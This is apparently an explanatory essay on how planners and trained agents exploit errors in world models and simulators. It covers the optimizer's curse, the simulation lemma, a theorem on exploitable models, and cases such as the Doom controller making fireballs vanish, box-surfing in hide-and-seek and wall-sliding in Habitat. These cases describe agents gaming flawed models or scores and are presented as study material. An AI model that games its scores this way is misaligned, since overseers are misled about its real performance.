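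Durán, a reliabilist, can reject a system with 95% accuracy because he doesn't equate reliability with a good score, which people can manufacture through their choice of data and settings. He wants *reliability indicators* from several sources, including technical performance, sound scientific practice and the scrutiny of a research community. He suggests that we trust a microscope because it was built using the laws of optics, its users are skilled, and a community can reject bad observations. By that standard, a code world model that has only reproduced some recorded games is closer to the photograph classifier than to the microscope.

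Oh and Jin agree with the reliabilist about prediction. If the robot's predicted arrival times have been right often enough in conditions like today's, its owner can believe the next one without knowing anything about doors. They disagree only about claims of mechanism. For planners, it is also unclear what "most of the time" should cover. Durán quotes the philosopher William Alston's requirement of favourable results over "an appropriate range of cases". A model can be right about 99% of the transitions in a building and wrong about the one door through which the planner sends every parcel. For a contrastive explanation, the range must also include actions that the agent keeps rejecting, which its record of successful deliveries doesn't cover.

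### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers had a similar dispute some years ago over *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the input features as the players, add them in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected prediction. This requires an assumption about the features that haven't been added yet. The *interventional* version, E[f(x) | do(S)], sets the known features S and breaks their connection with the others. The *observational* version, E[f(x) | S], keeps the connection, so the known features can also be used to infer something about the unknown ones.

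Suppose a model's score is twice a person's waist measurement, in units above average, and body mass index (BMI) is perfectly correlated with waist size. A person whose waist is one unit above average scores 2. The interventional version assigns 2 to waist and 0 to BMI, while the observational version assigns 1 to each, even though the model doesn't use BMI.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect as in the muddy courtyard example when they studied health data on 25,535 people. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. BMI wasn't an input, yet it received some of the credit in the observational values. BMI is correlated with features that predict death, but the model can't have used it to make its predictions.

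Critics had used such results to argue that one version or the other was wrong. Chen and colleagues hold that the right choice depends on the question, and they ran an experiment to support each version. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default. The researchers set up to ten of each applicant's features to average values, starting with the feature the explanation ranked highest. Predicted risk fell far faster when they followed the interventional ranking. An applicant who wants the loan has to change features the bank's model uses, so the explanation should be true to the model.

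For the other experiment, they took measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40 plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist wants credit spread across related genes so that all of them can be tested further, whichever ones a particular model happens to use.

They also found that the interventional version did about as well when they trained a different kind of model, one that spreads weight over related genes. Tuning and fitting that model took seconds, compared with six hours for computing the observational values. So when people want an explanation to be true of something outside the model, it can be better to improve the model and then explain it faithfully than to adjust the explanation. The choice between the two versions remains, and *Algorithms to estimate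 Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) classifies 24 algorithms partly by how they remove a feature.

Being "true to the data" is a weaker standard than being accurate about the world, because a planner's explanation also covers actions that nobody has tried, which the data don't include. In the gene experiment, the researchers could check the answers because they had chosen the 40 genes themselves.

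Still, their main point carries over to planners. An engineer debugging the robot wants the explanation–model link. "The door opens when the robot pushes it" is false of the building, but it leads her to the faulty rule. If the software had corrected its answer to match the facts and reported that the door was locked, she would have looked for a bug in the planner, which was working correctly.

An office manager who is counting on the parcel needs both links. The door has to open, and the explanation has to be faithful, because she learns from it that the plan depends on a door. Given the explanation about mud, she could walk to the courtyard, confirm everything it says, and still be waiting for a robot that is stuck somewhere else.

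How much she should check depends on what is in the parcel. Sullivan's *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* argues that the standard for validating a model against the world rises with the consequences of being wrong. Seven extra steps hardly matter if the robot is carrying leaflets, but somebody should try the door first if it is carrying blood to an operating theatre.

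## Why does planning seek out the errors in a model?

A planner sees only predicted returns, so it can't tell a good plan from one that the model overrates.

The corridor shows how strong the effect can be. If a run from cell 3 clears the wet patch, the world model is wrong about only one of the 12 possible moves, the run from cell 2 to the wet floor at cell 4. Of the 21 plans that reach cell 6 in the model, 6 include that run, so a robot that picked one of the 21 at random would fall 29% of the time. A robot that picks the fastest plan falls every time, because that plan includes the run.

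### The optimizer's curse

Even errors that cancel out on average have this effect. If a model estimates the returns of ten equally good plans with independent errors, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.5 on average (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022, *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*). The figures below for 100 and 1,000 plans come from a formula in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and those for the two largest numbers of plans come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions for the Mean* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014).

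| Equally good plans | Average overrating of the one that looks best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They wrote about executives who choose investments using an analyst's estimates, but the argument applies to anything that ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one.

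The curse is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the values are equal, the chosen option is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. With a spacing of one standard deviation this drops to 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. With a spacing of two, the figures are 0.21 and 92%. (The original paper had put the overrating at 0.22 and 0.05 in those two cases, because of an error in its simulation.)

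Vilkkumaa and Liesiö also looked for the effect in real decisions. California's transport department usually gives a road contract to the lowest bidder. Over 5,610 projects, the final costs exceeded the winning bids by $2.77 billion, or 11%. They estimate that 67% of the overrun (range 49 to 82%) came from selection, because the lowest bid is often too low, and 24% (range 0 to 45%) came from a general tendency to bid too low. Both ranges are wide.

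They warn that data on the chosen options alone can't separate the two causes. In one of their simulations, a general bias produced 44% of the disappointment, but a standard regression on the chosen options attributed all of it to that bias. Engineers who compare predicted and actual returns only for plans that a robot carried out could make the same mistake, concluding that the model is too optimistic everywhere when it might be right on average and wrong about the plans the planner chooses.

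The problem is worse when some estimates have larger errors than others. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö describe 20 options in two groups. In the first group, the true values vary a lot (a standard deviation of 4) and the estimates are fairly precise (an error of 1). In the second, the true values are similar (a standard deviation of 1) and the estimates are very rough (an error of 10). The best option is probably in the first group, but the highest estimate is much more likely to be in the second, even though the first group's estimates are also 2 too high on average. For a planner, the second group would be the plans that lead through parts of the environment where the model has little data.

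A program usually gets a transition exactly right or badly wrong, so normal noise is also a poor description of its errors. If each plan has a 1% chance of relying on a bug that adds 10 points to its predicted return, and all other predictions are exact, plans are overrated by only 0.1 points on average. But if the planner compares 100 equally good plans whose errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and the planner will then choose an overrated plan. With 1,000 plans, this is nearly certain.

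One known correction is to trust high estimates less. If the true returns of plans have mean μ and variance σ², and the estimates have noise of variance τ², the best guess for a plan with estimate v is

μ + (v − μ) · σ² / (σ² + τ²).

With a mean of 4 and both variances equal to 1, a predicted return of 7 becomes 5.5. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö show that choosing by the corrected values removes the expected disappointment if the variances are right. But when every plan has the same noise, the correction doesn't change the order of the plans, so the robot would still run down the corridor, with a lower predicted return.

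### When errors go together

The figures in the table are for plans with independent errors. In a world model, many plans share transitions and therefore share errors.

If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a common part with variance ρ and a separate part with variance 1 − ρ. The common part moves all the estimates up or down together, so it doesn't affect which plan ranks first. The average overrating is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75 it is half as large, so the best-looking of 100 plans is overrated by about 1.25 instead of 2.5.

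That is an average over many possible models. An agent has just one model, and the common part of its error may be large. If a robot's program overstates the life of its battery, the robot overrates every long trip, and comparing the trips with each other won't reveal the error.

Errors more often come in clusters. Suppose 1,000 delivery routes pass through ten doors, 100 through each, and the model's only errors are in its predictions about the doors. The planner is in effect choosing between ten noisy estimates, so the overrating is about 1.5 instead of 3.2. But a clustered error is harder to escape, because if someone forbids the chosen route, the planner will switch to one of the 99 others through the same door.

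### The simulation lemma

The *simulation lemma*, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002, limits how far errors in individual transitions can push a predicted return from the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford, uses a version that Lobel and Parr proved in 2024.

It needs three quantities. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The *effective horizon* is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible return. Finally, δ measures the model's error. For each state and action, take the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any set of next states; δ is the worst such difference anywhere. Then, for every policy π,

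|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

A patrol robot earns 1 point for every step it begins on its feet. In its world model it never falls, so its predicted return is Ĵ = h. On the real floor it falls with probability δ at each step and earns nothing afterwards. Its true return satisfies J = 1 + γ(1 − δ)J, which gives J = h / (1 + (h − 1)δ). The gap between the predicted and true returns equals the limit in the lemma, so no smaller limit can hold in general.

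With γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10. If δ is 0.01, the model predicts a return of 10 and the robot gets 9.17, a loss of about 8%. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100, and with the same 1% error the model predicts a return of 100 and the robot gets about 50.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, derive a related limit for deterministic systems with continuous states, such as robot arms. It has one term for errors in predicted rewards and another for errors in predicted states, which depends on how strongly the dynamics, the reward and the policy react to small changes. Suppose γ is 0.9, the policy always takes the same action, the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between states, and differences between states neither grow nor shrink from one step to the next. An error of 0.01 in each predicted reward can then shift the return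 by at most 0.1, while an equally large error in each predicted state can shift it by up to 0.9. State errors can shift the return more because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

Such limits are usually much larger than the actual gap. Timor and colleagues tested theirs on 525 simulated systems. It held in every one, but the median limit was about 65 times as large as the gap. In a few systems, the gap came within 0.1% of the limit.

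For a code world model, the lemma's main weakness is that δ describes the worst transition. When transitions are deterministic, a wrong prediction gives probability 1 to a state that never follows, so a single false transition makes δ equal to 1. The limit then becomes h − 1, which is every reward except the first. This limit is the same for a program that is wrong about one transition in a million as for one that is wrong about all of them.

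### Errors count where the plan goes

A more exact calculation looks at one plan at a time. Let s be the state that actually follows each step of the plan, and ŝ the state that the model predicts for that step from the same starting point. V̂ is the return that the model predicts for the rest of the plan. If the model gets the rewards right, then

Ĵ − J = sum over the steps of [V̂(ŝ) − V̂(s)].

In the corridor, the first run takes the robot to cell 2, as the model predicted, so it adds nothing to the gap between the predicted 7 points and the actual −2. The model predicts that the second run will take the robot to cell 4, and that it will earn another 9 points from there. Instead, the robot falls and can't earn any more, which accounts for the whole gap of 9. The gap would be the same even if the model were also wrong about all ten other moves.

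The sum includes only states that the plan visits in the environment, whereas accuracy on recorded test data is an average over a different set of states. If a model is wrong about 1 in 1,000 transitions in a log, and the planner chooses a three-step route that includes the wrong one, the error rate along that route is one in three. The planner's query distribution, meaning the states and actions it queries the model about during its search, also differs from the log, and planners with different goals can query quite different parts of the same model.

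A model's average accuracy has little to do with how well it ranks routes, as two models of the parcel robot's building show. The door is locked, so trying it first takes 10 steps, while going through the courtyard takes 7. The first model is right about everything except the lock. It predicts 3 steps for the door and 7 for the courtyard, so the planner picks the door. The second model overestimates every journey by 20%. It predicts 12 and 8.4 steps, so the planner correctly picks the courtyard. Yet on a log of journeys that don't involve the door, the first model's predictions would all be right and the second's would all be wrong.

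### When can a model reverse the true ranking?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* builds its whole theory on ranking. It calls a model and an environment *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′), but J(π′) > J(π).

The corridor example meets this definition, with running as π and walking as π′. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, so a model can be exploitable even if no planner ever picks the worse policy.

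The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and the same correct reward function in the model and the environment. Policies may choose actions at random, for example by running 70% of the time. The main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its probabilities. For such a set, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the environment, unless it gives every policy the same value or orders all the policies exactly as the environment does.

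A model that doesn't preserve the ranking must, by definition, disagree with it somewhere. The theorem adds that the disagreement can't consist only of ties. This rules out a coarse model that treats some policies as equal when they aren't, yet never ranks a worse one above a better one.

The proof looks at small changes to a policy. At any policy, some direction of change raises J fastest, and some direction raises Ĵ fastest. If the two directions differ, some step raises one and lowers the other, so the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. If the directions are the same throughout even a small region of policies, the algebra of returns implies that the model and the environment rank all policies the same way.

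The theorem still applies when the agent is restricted to policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies when the agent is restricted to nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state.

The paper adapts its definition from work on *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores well on the stated reward without doing what its designer wanted. Every reversal caused by a wrong model corresponds to one that a wrong reward could have caused, but some reversals caused by a wrong reward have no counterpart caused by a wrong model. If the reward only counts left-button presses, for example, a model's errors about what follows a press can't change the return of an agent that always presses left.

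A second theorem asks when large reversals are impossible. It counts a reversal only if both differences in return exceed a tolerance ε. For that to happen, the model has to be off by more than ε about at least one of the two policies, so the simulation lemma rules it out as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this *safe horizon* is 11. It rises to about 33 if the model is ten times as accurate. For a deterministic program with one false transition, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 1 + ε, which guarantees almost nothing.

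### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't establish how large a reversal will be or how often a planner will encounter one. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. In its three-state example, where the highest possible return is 10, a model with a worst error of 0.81 reverses the ranking by at most 0.66. Another model has a smaller worst error, 0.64, but a reversal of 4.35. A model's worst error is therefore not enough to predict how badly it will misrank policies.

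The main theorem also doesn't cover a planner that compares a fixed list of action sequences, like the 21 plans in the corridor. Such a list is finite and involves no chance, so it doesn't allow the small adjustments that the proof relies on. The paper claims that exploitation persists in finite sets, but its counterexample supports a narrower claim. The counterexample is a set of three policies that every possible model ranks correctly. It disproves a general guarantee that a model can rank policies differently from the truth and still be safe, but it doesn't show that finite lists are dangerous. The corridor shows that a finite list can contain a reversal, but each list has to be checked individually. Conditions for finite sets remain an open question, as do continuous states and hidden information.

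### Three failures that look alike

Errors in a model can hurt an agent even when they don't steer the planner toward any particular plan, so people may be too quick to blame exploitation when a plan goes wrong.

In the corridor, the planner ran into the false transition every time, while a random choice among the same plans did so 29% of the time. If the chosen plans meet an error more often than plans picked without regard to the model, the planner is favoring plans that contain the error. A more thorough search makes this worse, because it is more likely to find the overrated plan.

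A missing rule affects a planner differently. Suppose a chess program's author forgot *en passant*, the rule that sometimes lets a pawn capture an enemy pawn that has just moved two squares. The program may leave its pawns open to this capture about as often as other players would, but it never guards against the capture or makes it. Searching harder won't reveal the rule, because the program doesn't contain it. Similarly, a robot whose map lacks a service hatch will take a longer route that works exactly as predicted.

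One missing rule can cause both failures. The model also omits the wet floor on the fastest route, which makes that route look better than it is. If the wet floor were somewhere no fast route went, the model would still omit it, but the robot would rarely fall.

Finally, errors can accumulate over a plan even when the planner doesn't select for them and the model isn't missing a rule. A robot whose model is off by 1 mm at each step could be 20 mm from its predicted position after 20 steps. If the dynamics also enlarge existing differences by 20% a step, as they might for something that is losing its balance, the error grows to about 187 mm. The gap grows with the length of the plan, whether the plan is good, bad or random.

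The two problems also have different remedies. Frequent measurement limits accumulated error, while addressing blindness requires information from outside the model. An engineer whose robot does worse than the model predicted should therefore run some randomly chosen plans before deciding what went wrong.

### When there is little to exploit

Planning with an imperfect model can still work, and a shorter horizon limits how much the model's errors can affect the return. By the lemma, an error of δ = 0.01 can shift the return by at most 8% of its maximum when the effective horizon is 10, and by at most 1% when it is 2. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* connects this to a 2015 finding by Jiang and colleagues that planners should use a shorter horizon when data is scarce. Model-based policy optimization, which Janner and colleagues published in 2019, likewise trains its policy on short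 simulated stretches instead of whole trajectories.

Replanning after every step keeps the 187 mm from building up and lets the robot abandon a plan when the predicted advantage doesn't appear. Replanning helps less if the first mistaken step does permanent damage, as the fall does, or if nothing the robot measures along the way contradicts the model.

A short horizon has its own drawback. The corridor planner that looks only two moves ahead avoids the fall only because it walks by default. With the value function that rewards distance, it runs and falls. The value estimated where the search stops can be wrong, just as a transition can, and the planner will favour plans that end where that estimate is too high.

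The size of the problem therefore depends on how many plans the planner compares, how much they really differ, how far ahead it looks, and where the errors are. Measuring the gaps between predicted and actual returns in practice requires experiments.

### The plans that get explained

People ask a robot to explain what it does, not the thousands of plans it discarded. If the planner favours overrated plans, the plans it explains are a biased sample, and the reasons given for them should be false more often than the model's average accuracy suggests. This is an inference from the theory, and none of the works above measured how often explanations are false.

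The earlier example of a program with rare bugs shows how large this effect could be. In that example, 1% of plans rely on a bug, so an explanation of a random plan has a 1% chance of citing a false advantage. If the planner picks the best of 10 equally good plans, the chance rises to about 10%, and with 100 plans it is 63%. These figures assume that the bugs are independent and always large enough to decide the choice. If one plan is better than the rest by more than any bug could add, the chance falls back to 1%.

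An explanation is more likely to be wrong in the reason it gives for choosing a plan than in its other details. When a plan is chosen because the model overrates it, the explanation cites the advantage that the model wrongly gives it. In "The robot chose the door because the door opens at a push", the claim that the door opens at a push is more likely to be false than a remark about the length of the hall, even if both come from the same program.

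Contrastive explanations exaggerate the chosen plan's advantage because they combine an overestimate of that plan with an underestimate of the rejected one. When two plans are equally good and their estimates have independent noise of standard deviation 1, the winner is overrated by 0.56 on average and the loser is underrated by the same amount, so the explanation will show an average advantage of about 1.1 where there is none.

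The questions people ask may add to this. Someone who knows that the door is locked is more likely to ask why the robot is heading for it than to ask about a trip round the courtyard. But a surprising choice can also mean that the planner has found a route the person hadn't thought of, and a faithful explanation would sound equally confident in both cases.

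## What have planners exploited in learned models and hand-written simulators?

The best-known case comes from a neural network's imitation of the computer game Doom. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used a level called Take Cover, in which monsters across a room throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to a maximum of 2,100, or about a minute. The level counts as solved when an agent averages more than 750 over 100 games in a row.

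They trained an agent to dodge the fireballs without letting it practise in Doom itself:

1. A program that chose its moves at random played 10,000 games, and they recorded the video and the moves.
2. A first network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers.
3. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from the current numbers, the chosen move and a memory of the game so far. This network is the world model.
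4. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted a small controller with 1,088 parameters so that it survived for as long as possible inside the world model.
5. They moved the finished controller into Doom.

In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some simulated games. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which is impossible in Doom itself. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for the failure. First, the controller reached states unlike those in the recorded games, and the network's predictions for these states were wrong. Second, the controller could see the network's memory, much as if a player could read the game engine's internal variables, which made it easier to find moves that manipulated that memory.

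### Why randomness helped

The Doom model predicts a range of possible next frames, and the software draws one of them. The *temperature*, τ, controls how random the draw is. The usual method raises the probability of each outcome to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a monster has a 20% chance of firing at τ = 1, it has a 23% chance at τ = 1.15 and about a one-in-a-million chance at τ = 0.1.

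Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then had each one play 100 games of Doom. The last column is the difference between the two averages.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in Doom | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 | −174 |
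| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 | −21 |

Random play scores about 210 in Doom, so the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the world model had learned nothing useful. Choosing the temperature by the score in the world model would have meant choosing 0.10, which produced the worst player of the five.

A higher temperature brought the fireballs back and made tricks less dependable. Putting out a fireball relies on the network responding to certain moves in a certain way, so if the next frame is partly random, the trick will sometimes fail, while dodging still works. The last row suggests that too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the controller learns less. Ha and Schmidhuber needed scores from Doom to find the right amount, because it can't be determined from the world model alone.

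The row for 0.10 has the largest gap but is weak evidence of exploitation. At that temperature the monsters don't fire, no matter what the agent does, so almost any policy gets a nearly perfect score and the controller has nothing to discover. The model is missing a rule, like the chess program without *en passant*. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence, because the agent had to move in a particular way to make them vanish.

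### Learned models with smaller gaps

Exploitation on this scale isn't inevitable. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained policies on short stretches of simulated experience, each starting from a state the agent had visited in the environment. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the stretches grew from 1 step to 15 during training, although the full task lasts 1,000 steps. The trained policy's returns in the model and in the environment were highly correlated. Across all their tasks, the model tended to predict lower returns than the policy earned, whereas exploitation would make the predictions too high.

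They conclude that a policy trained this way "may not exploit the model at all" if the stretches are short enough. The hedge is reasonable, since the comparison they plot is for Hopper and they say their models of other tasks weren't necessarily as accurate. Stretches of 200 steps were still accurate enough to use but gave worse policies than short ones, and at 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. They also trained several networks and picked one at random for each predicted step, so a trick that works on only one network will often fail. Raising the temperature in Doom had roughly the same effect.

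Unlike Janner and colleagues' policy, the planner in Spieler and Behnke's *Dream-MPC* (2026) searches the model when it acts. In the version they tested for exploitation, it proposes five sequences of actions, each 15 steps long, and adjusts each once in the direction that raises the predicted return fastest. Like other forms of model-predictive control, it replans after every move. The differences between predicted and actual returns were small when they tested three trained agents for ten episodes each on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright.

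Spieler and Behnke suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning explain this. The size of the search probably matters too. Their planner queries the model 75 times before each move, while PlaNet, an older planner in the same comparison, queries it 120,000 times and so has far more chances to find an overrated plan. They checked for exploitation on only one task, which the agent had not mastered, averaging 147 points out of a possible 1,000. On some other tasks, a longer horizon or more rounds of adjustment made the planner perform worse, possibly because the model was inaccurate.

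Both of these tests took place in simulation, but Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report on work with physical robots, mostly at Google. One system learns to predict the video that a robot's camera will record if the arm makes certain movements, then searches for movements whose predicted video ends close to a goal that a person has set, such as an apple on a plate. It has succeeded in moving apples, staplers and clothes, but the planner can also exploit errors in the model and in the measure of success, which makes its performance inconsistent. Ibarz and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens. They found that planning with the model worked well when the recorded data covered a wide range of states and actions. Where the data couldn't cover that range, they let the robot carry out the plans that the model overrated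 and retrained the model on the results.

### Creatures that fall over and seekers that surf

Janner and colleagues measured the "real" returns in MuJoCo, a hand-written physics simulator. Simulators have errors too, and people who use evolution to design programs or simulated creatures have been finding these errors for decades. This kind of evolution is also a search, which makes variants, scores each one in the simulator and keeps the best.

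*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects first-hand accounts from the field. Many digital evolution researchers can describe evolving programs that exposed unnoticed bugs in a simulator's code. According to the collection, nobody knows how common this is because researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the new result, reporting the surprise as a single data point or not at all.

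In one example from the collection, tall creatures were supposed to evolve a way of moving around. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the creatures fell over and somersaulted instead. The flaw was in the score, which rewarded covering ground by any means. The physics may have been fine, since a real tower that topples also ends up some distance from where it stood, though this case often appears alongside simulator bugs.

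The physics was at fault in the hide-and-seek game from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams of agents played in MuJoCo, with boxes they could move and lock in place. One team's only goal was to hide, and the other's was to find the hiders. An agent lost 10 points if it strayed too far outside an 18-metre square. Agents also had a grab action that bound them to the nearest object until they let go.

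According to Kadian and colleagues, the agents learned to "surf" on top of obstacles. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it is attached to the box, so when the agent moves itself, the box moves too. A person standing on a crate can't do this, because to go forward they have to push against the crate itself, which pushes back. Anyone who has stood on a box can recognise this error without seeing a robot fail.

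### Robots that slid along walls

The best-measured case comes from Habitat, a simulator in which agents learn to navigate scanned homes and offices. When an agent bumps into a wall, Habitat by default lets it slide along the wall. Many simulators and game engines do the same because it makes movement smoother for human players. The robot that Kadian and colleagues used has bumpers that make it stop when it hits something.

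Trained agents learned to exploit the sliding by steering into obstacles and slipping round them. The scoring also overstated their efficiency. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from its start to its end, even if the line passed through a wall, so an agent could appear to travel less than the shortest possible route.

To find out how much this mattered, Kadian and colleagues set up cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, scanned it and loaded the scan into Habitat. Nine agents then drove the same routes in the real room and in the simulation. The real runs numbered 405 and took about 40 hours. Kadian and colleagues then correlated the agents' simulated and real results. A correlation near 1 means the simulator predicts which agents will do better on the robot, and one near 0 means it doesn't. "Efficiency" here is success weighted by how close the agent's route was to the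 shortest one.

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order by efficiency | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

Both columns show the same nine agents without retraining, so the improvement is in the simulator's predictions rather than the agents' driving. The improvement is a little smaller than it looks, for two reasons. With sliding on, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The right-hand column also shows the best of 22 combinations of settings, selected and evaluated on the same runs, so the figures would probably be lower in a new room or with new agents.

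When the simulator allowed sliding, two agents that estimated distances from colour images ranked in the opposite order to their ranking on the robot. In the simulator, the agent trained with sliding had an efficiency of 0.80, and the one trained without it had 0.75. On the robot, they scored 0.58 and 0.66 respectively. With sliding off, the simulator ranking matched the robot ranking.

Kadian and colleagues write that agents that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but their own measurements are milder. The three agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, and the six trained without it averaged 0.55. Disastrous failures may require a more cluttered room. With sliding on, the simulator did overestimate the first group's scores more, by 0.16 on average compared with 0.08 for the second group. The groups are small and also differed in how much random noise their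 training included, so these comparisons are rough.

### Sliding again in 2025

The sliding setting was still causing problems years later. Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, studied agents that receive a photograph of a place and have to go there. A small neural network trained only on rewards had reportedly reached 92% success, close to the 94% of DEBiT, a larger agent whose vision had been trained separately beforehand. They found in the published code that the small network's developers had left sliding on, while DEBiT's had turned it off. So they trained both kinds of agent with sliding on and with it off. The table gives success rates in simulation.

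| Training and test | Small network | DEBiT |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested with sliding | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| Trained and tested without sliding | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Trained with sliding, tested without | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| Trained with sliding, then trained further and tested without | 65.7% | 79.6% |

Agents that had learned to slide mostly failed by running out of time. They got stuck against obstacles far from the goal, probably because they kept trying to slide along them.

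The first column also shows that, when tested without sliding, the small network did better if it had trained with sliding (54.6%) than without it (31.7%). Monaci and colleagues conjecture that an agent that can't slide early in training gets stuck so often that it rarely gets near the goal, and so never learns to recognise it. DEBiT, which could already compare images, gained nothing from training with sliding. Training in a simulator with a false rule can therefore help, even though explanations that cite the rule will be wrong about any real building.

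### Which world is the explanation about?

The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a competition, took place entirely inside the simulator. Sliding was one of the simulator's rules, so an agent that cut a corner by sliding was right about the environment it acted in. In the notation of the earlier sections, Habitat was P. When Kadian and colleagues put agents on a robot with bumpers, the room became P and Habitat became P̂, an imperfect model of it. Driving into the wall no longer shortened the route, even though no one had changed the code.

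As long as an agent stays in its training simulator, a bug in that simulator is a fact about the agent's environment. We therefore need to know where the agent will act before we can judge whether an explanation is world-accurate.

| Case | Why the behaviour scored well | Where that is true | Where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | "Stepping this way puts out the fireball." | In the neural network | In Doom |
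| Tall creatures | "Falling over carries the body forward." | In the simulator, and for real towers | Nowhere, though it isn't walking |
| Hide-and-seek | "Grabbing the box underfoot lets the seeker ride it." | In the game's physics | In a room with real boxes |
| Habitat | "Sliding along the wall shortens the route." | In Habitat with sliding on | With sliding off, and in the lab |

An explanation can also become false because the environment changes. A simulator that matches a robot's fingers when they are new, for example, becomes less accurate as they wear down. Ibarz and colleagues found that this wear lowered the success of their best grasping policy by 5% after as few as 800 grasps, and they report that a walking policy can stop working within weeks as the hardware ages.

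Some of the errors that matter most on real robots are omissions. For legged robots, Ibarz and colleagues found that the main problems were inaccurate motor models and simulators that left out *latency*, the delay between measuring the robot's state and acting on it. An explanation such as "The robot puts its foot down now because it is starting to tip" may be true in a simulator without delays, but on the real robot the foot comes down late.

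### Planners and trained policies

The reasons in the table explain why training favoured each behaviour, not what the agents computed when they acted. The Doom controller multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results and moves. It doesn't look ahead, so it never steps left because it predicts that the step will put out a fireball. Evolution kept its weights because agents that had them lived longer in the model. The navigation agents are also trained policies, so an explanation that gives Habitat's sliding rule as the agent's reason isn't model-faithful, just as the rules of Connect Four don't explain the moves of a network that has only trained on them.

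A planner uses its model before every move, so if an engineer turns off sliding in its simulator, its next plan will go round the wall. A trained policy keeps relying on sliding until someone retrains it, and even 100 million more steps of training brought Monaci and colleagues' small network only from 54.6% to 65.7%. A planner can also record the return it predicted for each plan, which people can compare with what happened, while a policy usually leaves a record only of its actions. Some agents combine the two, such as Dream-MPC, which improves a trained policy's suggestions by searching the model. A full explanation of one of its moves therefore has to mention both the policy and the search.

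The simulator cases are limited evidence about planners, because nearly all the well-documented ones involve agents that evolved or trained in the simulator over many generations or millions of steps. They show that an optimiser will find errors that its designers missed. A planner maximises the same kind of predicted score, so it should tend to exploit the same errors. But it searches only briefly and from a single state, so we can't tell from these cases how often it would find them.

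### Planning domains with missing preconditions

Planning domains written in PDDL are hand-written models that planners do search directly. Here is an action from a domain for the parcel robot:

```
(:action push-door
  :parameters (?d)
  :precondition (robot-at ?d)
  :effect (open ?d))
```

If a domain's author forgets to require that a door be unlocked, the planner will plan a route through the locked door whenever that saves steps. It can even prove, correctly, that no shorter plan exists in the domain.

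Not every mistake in a domain attracts the planner.

| Mistake | Example | What the planner does | How people find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The door needn't be unlocked | Uses the action where it can't work | The action fails |
| Unnecessary precondition | The robot needs a key for a door without a lock | Avoids an action that would work | Often they don't, because the detour works |
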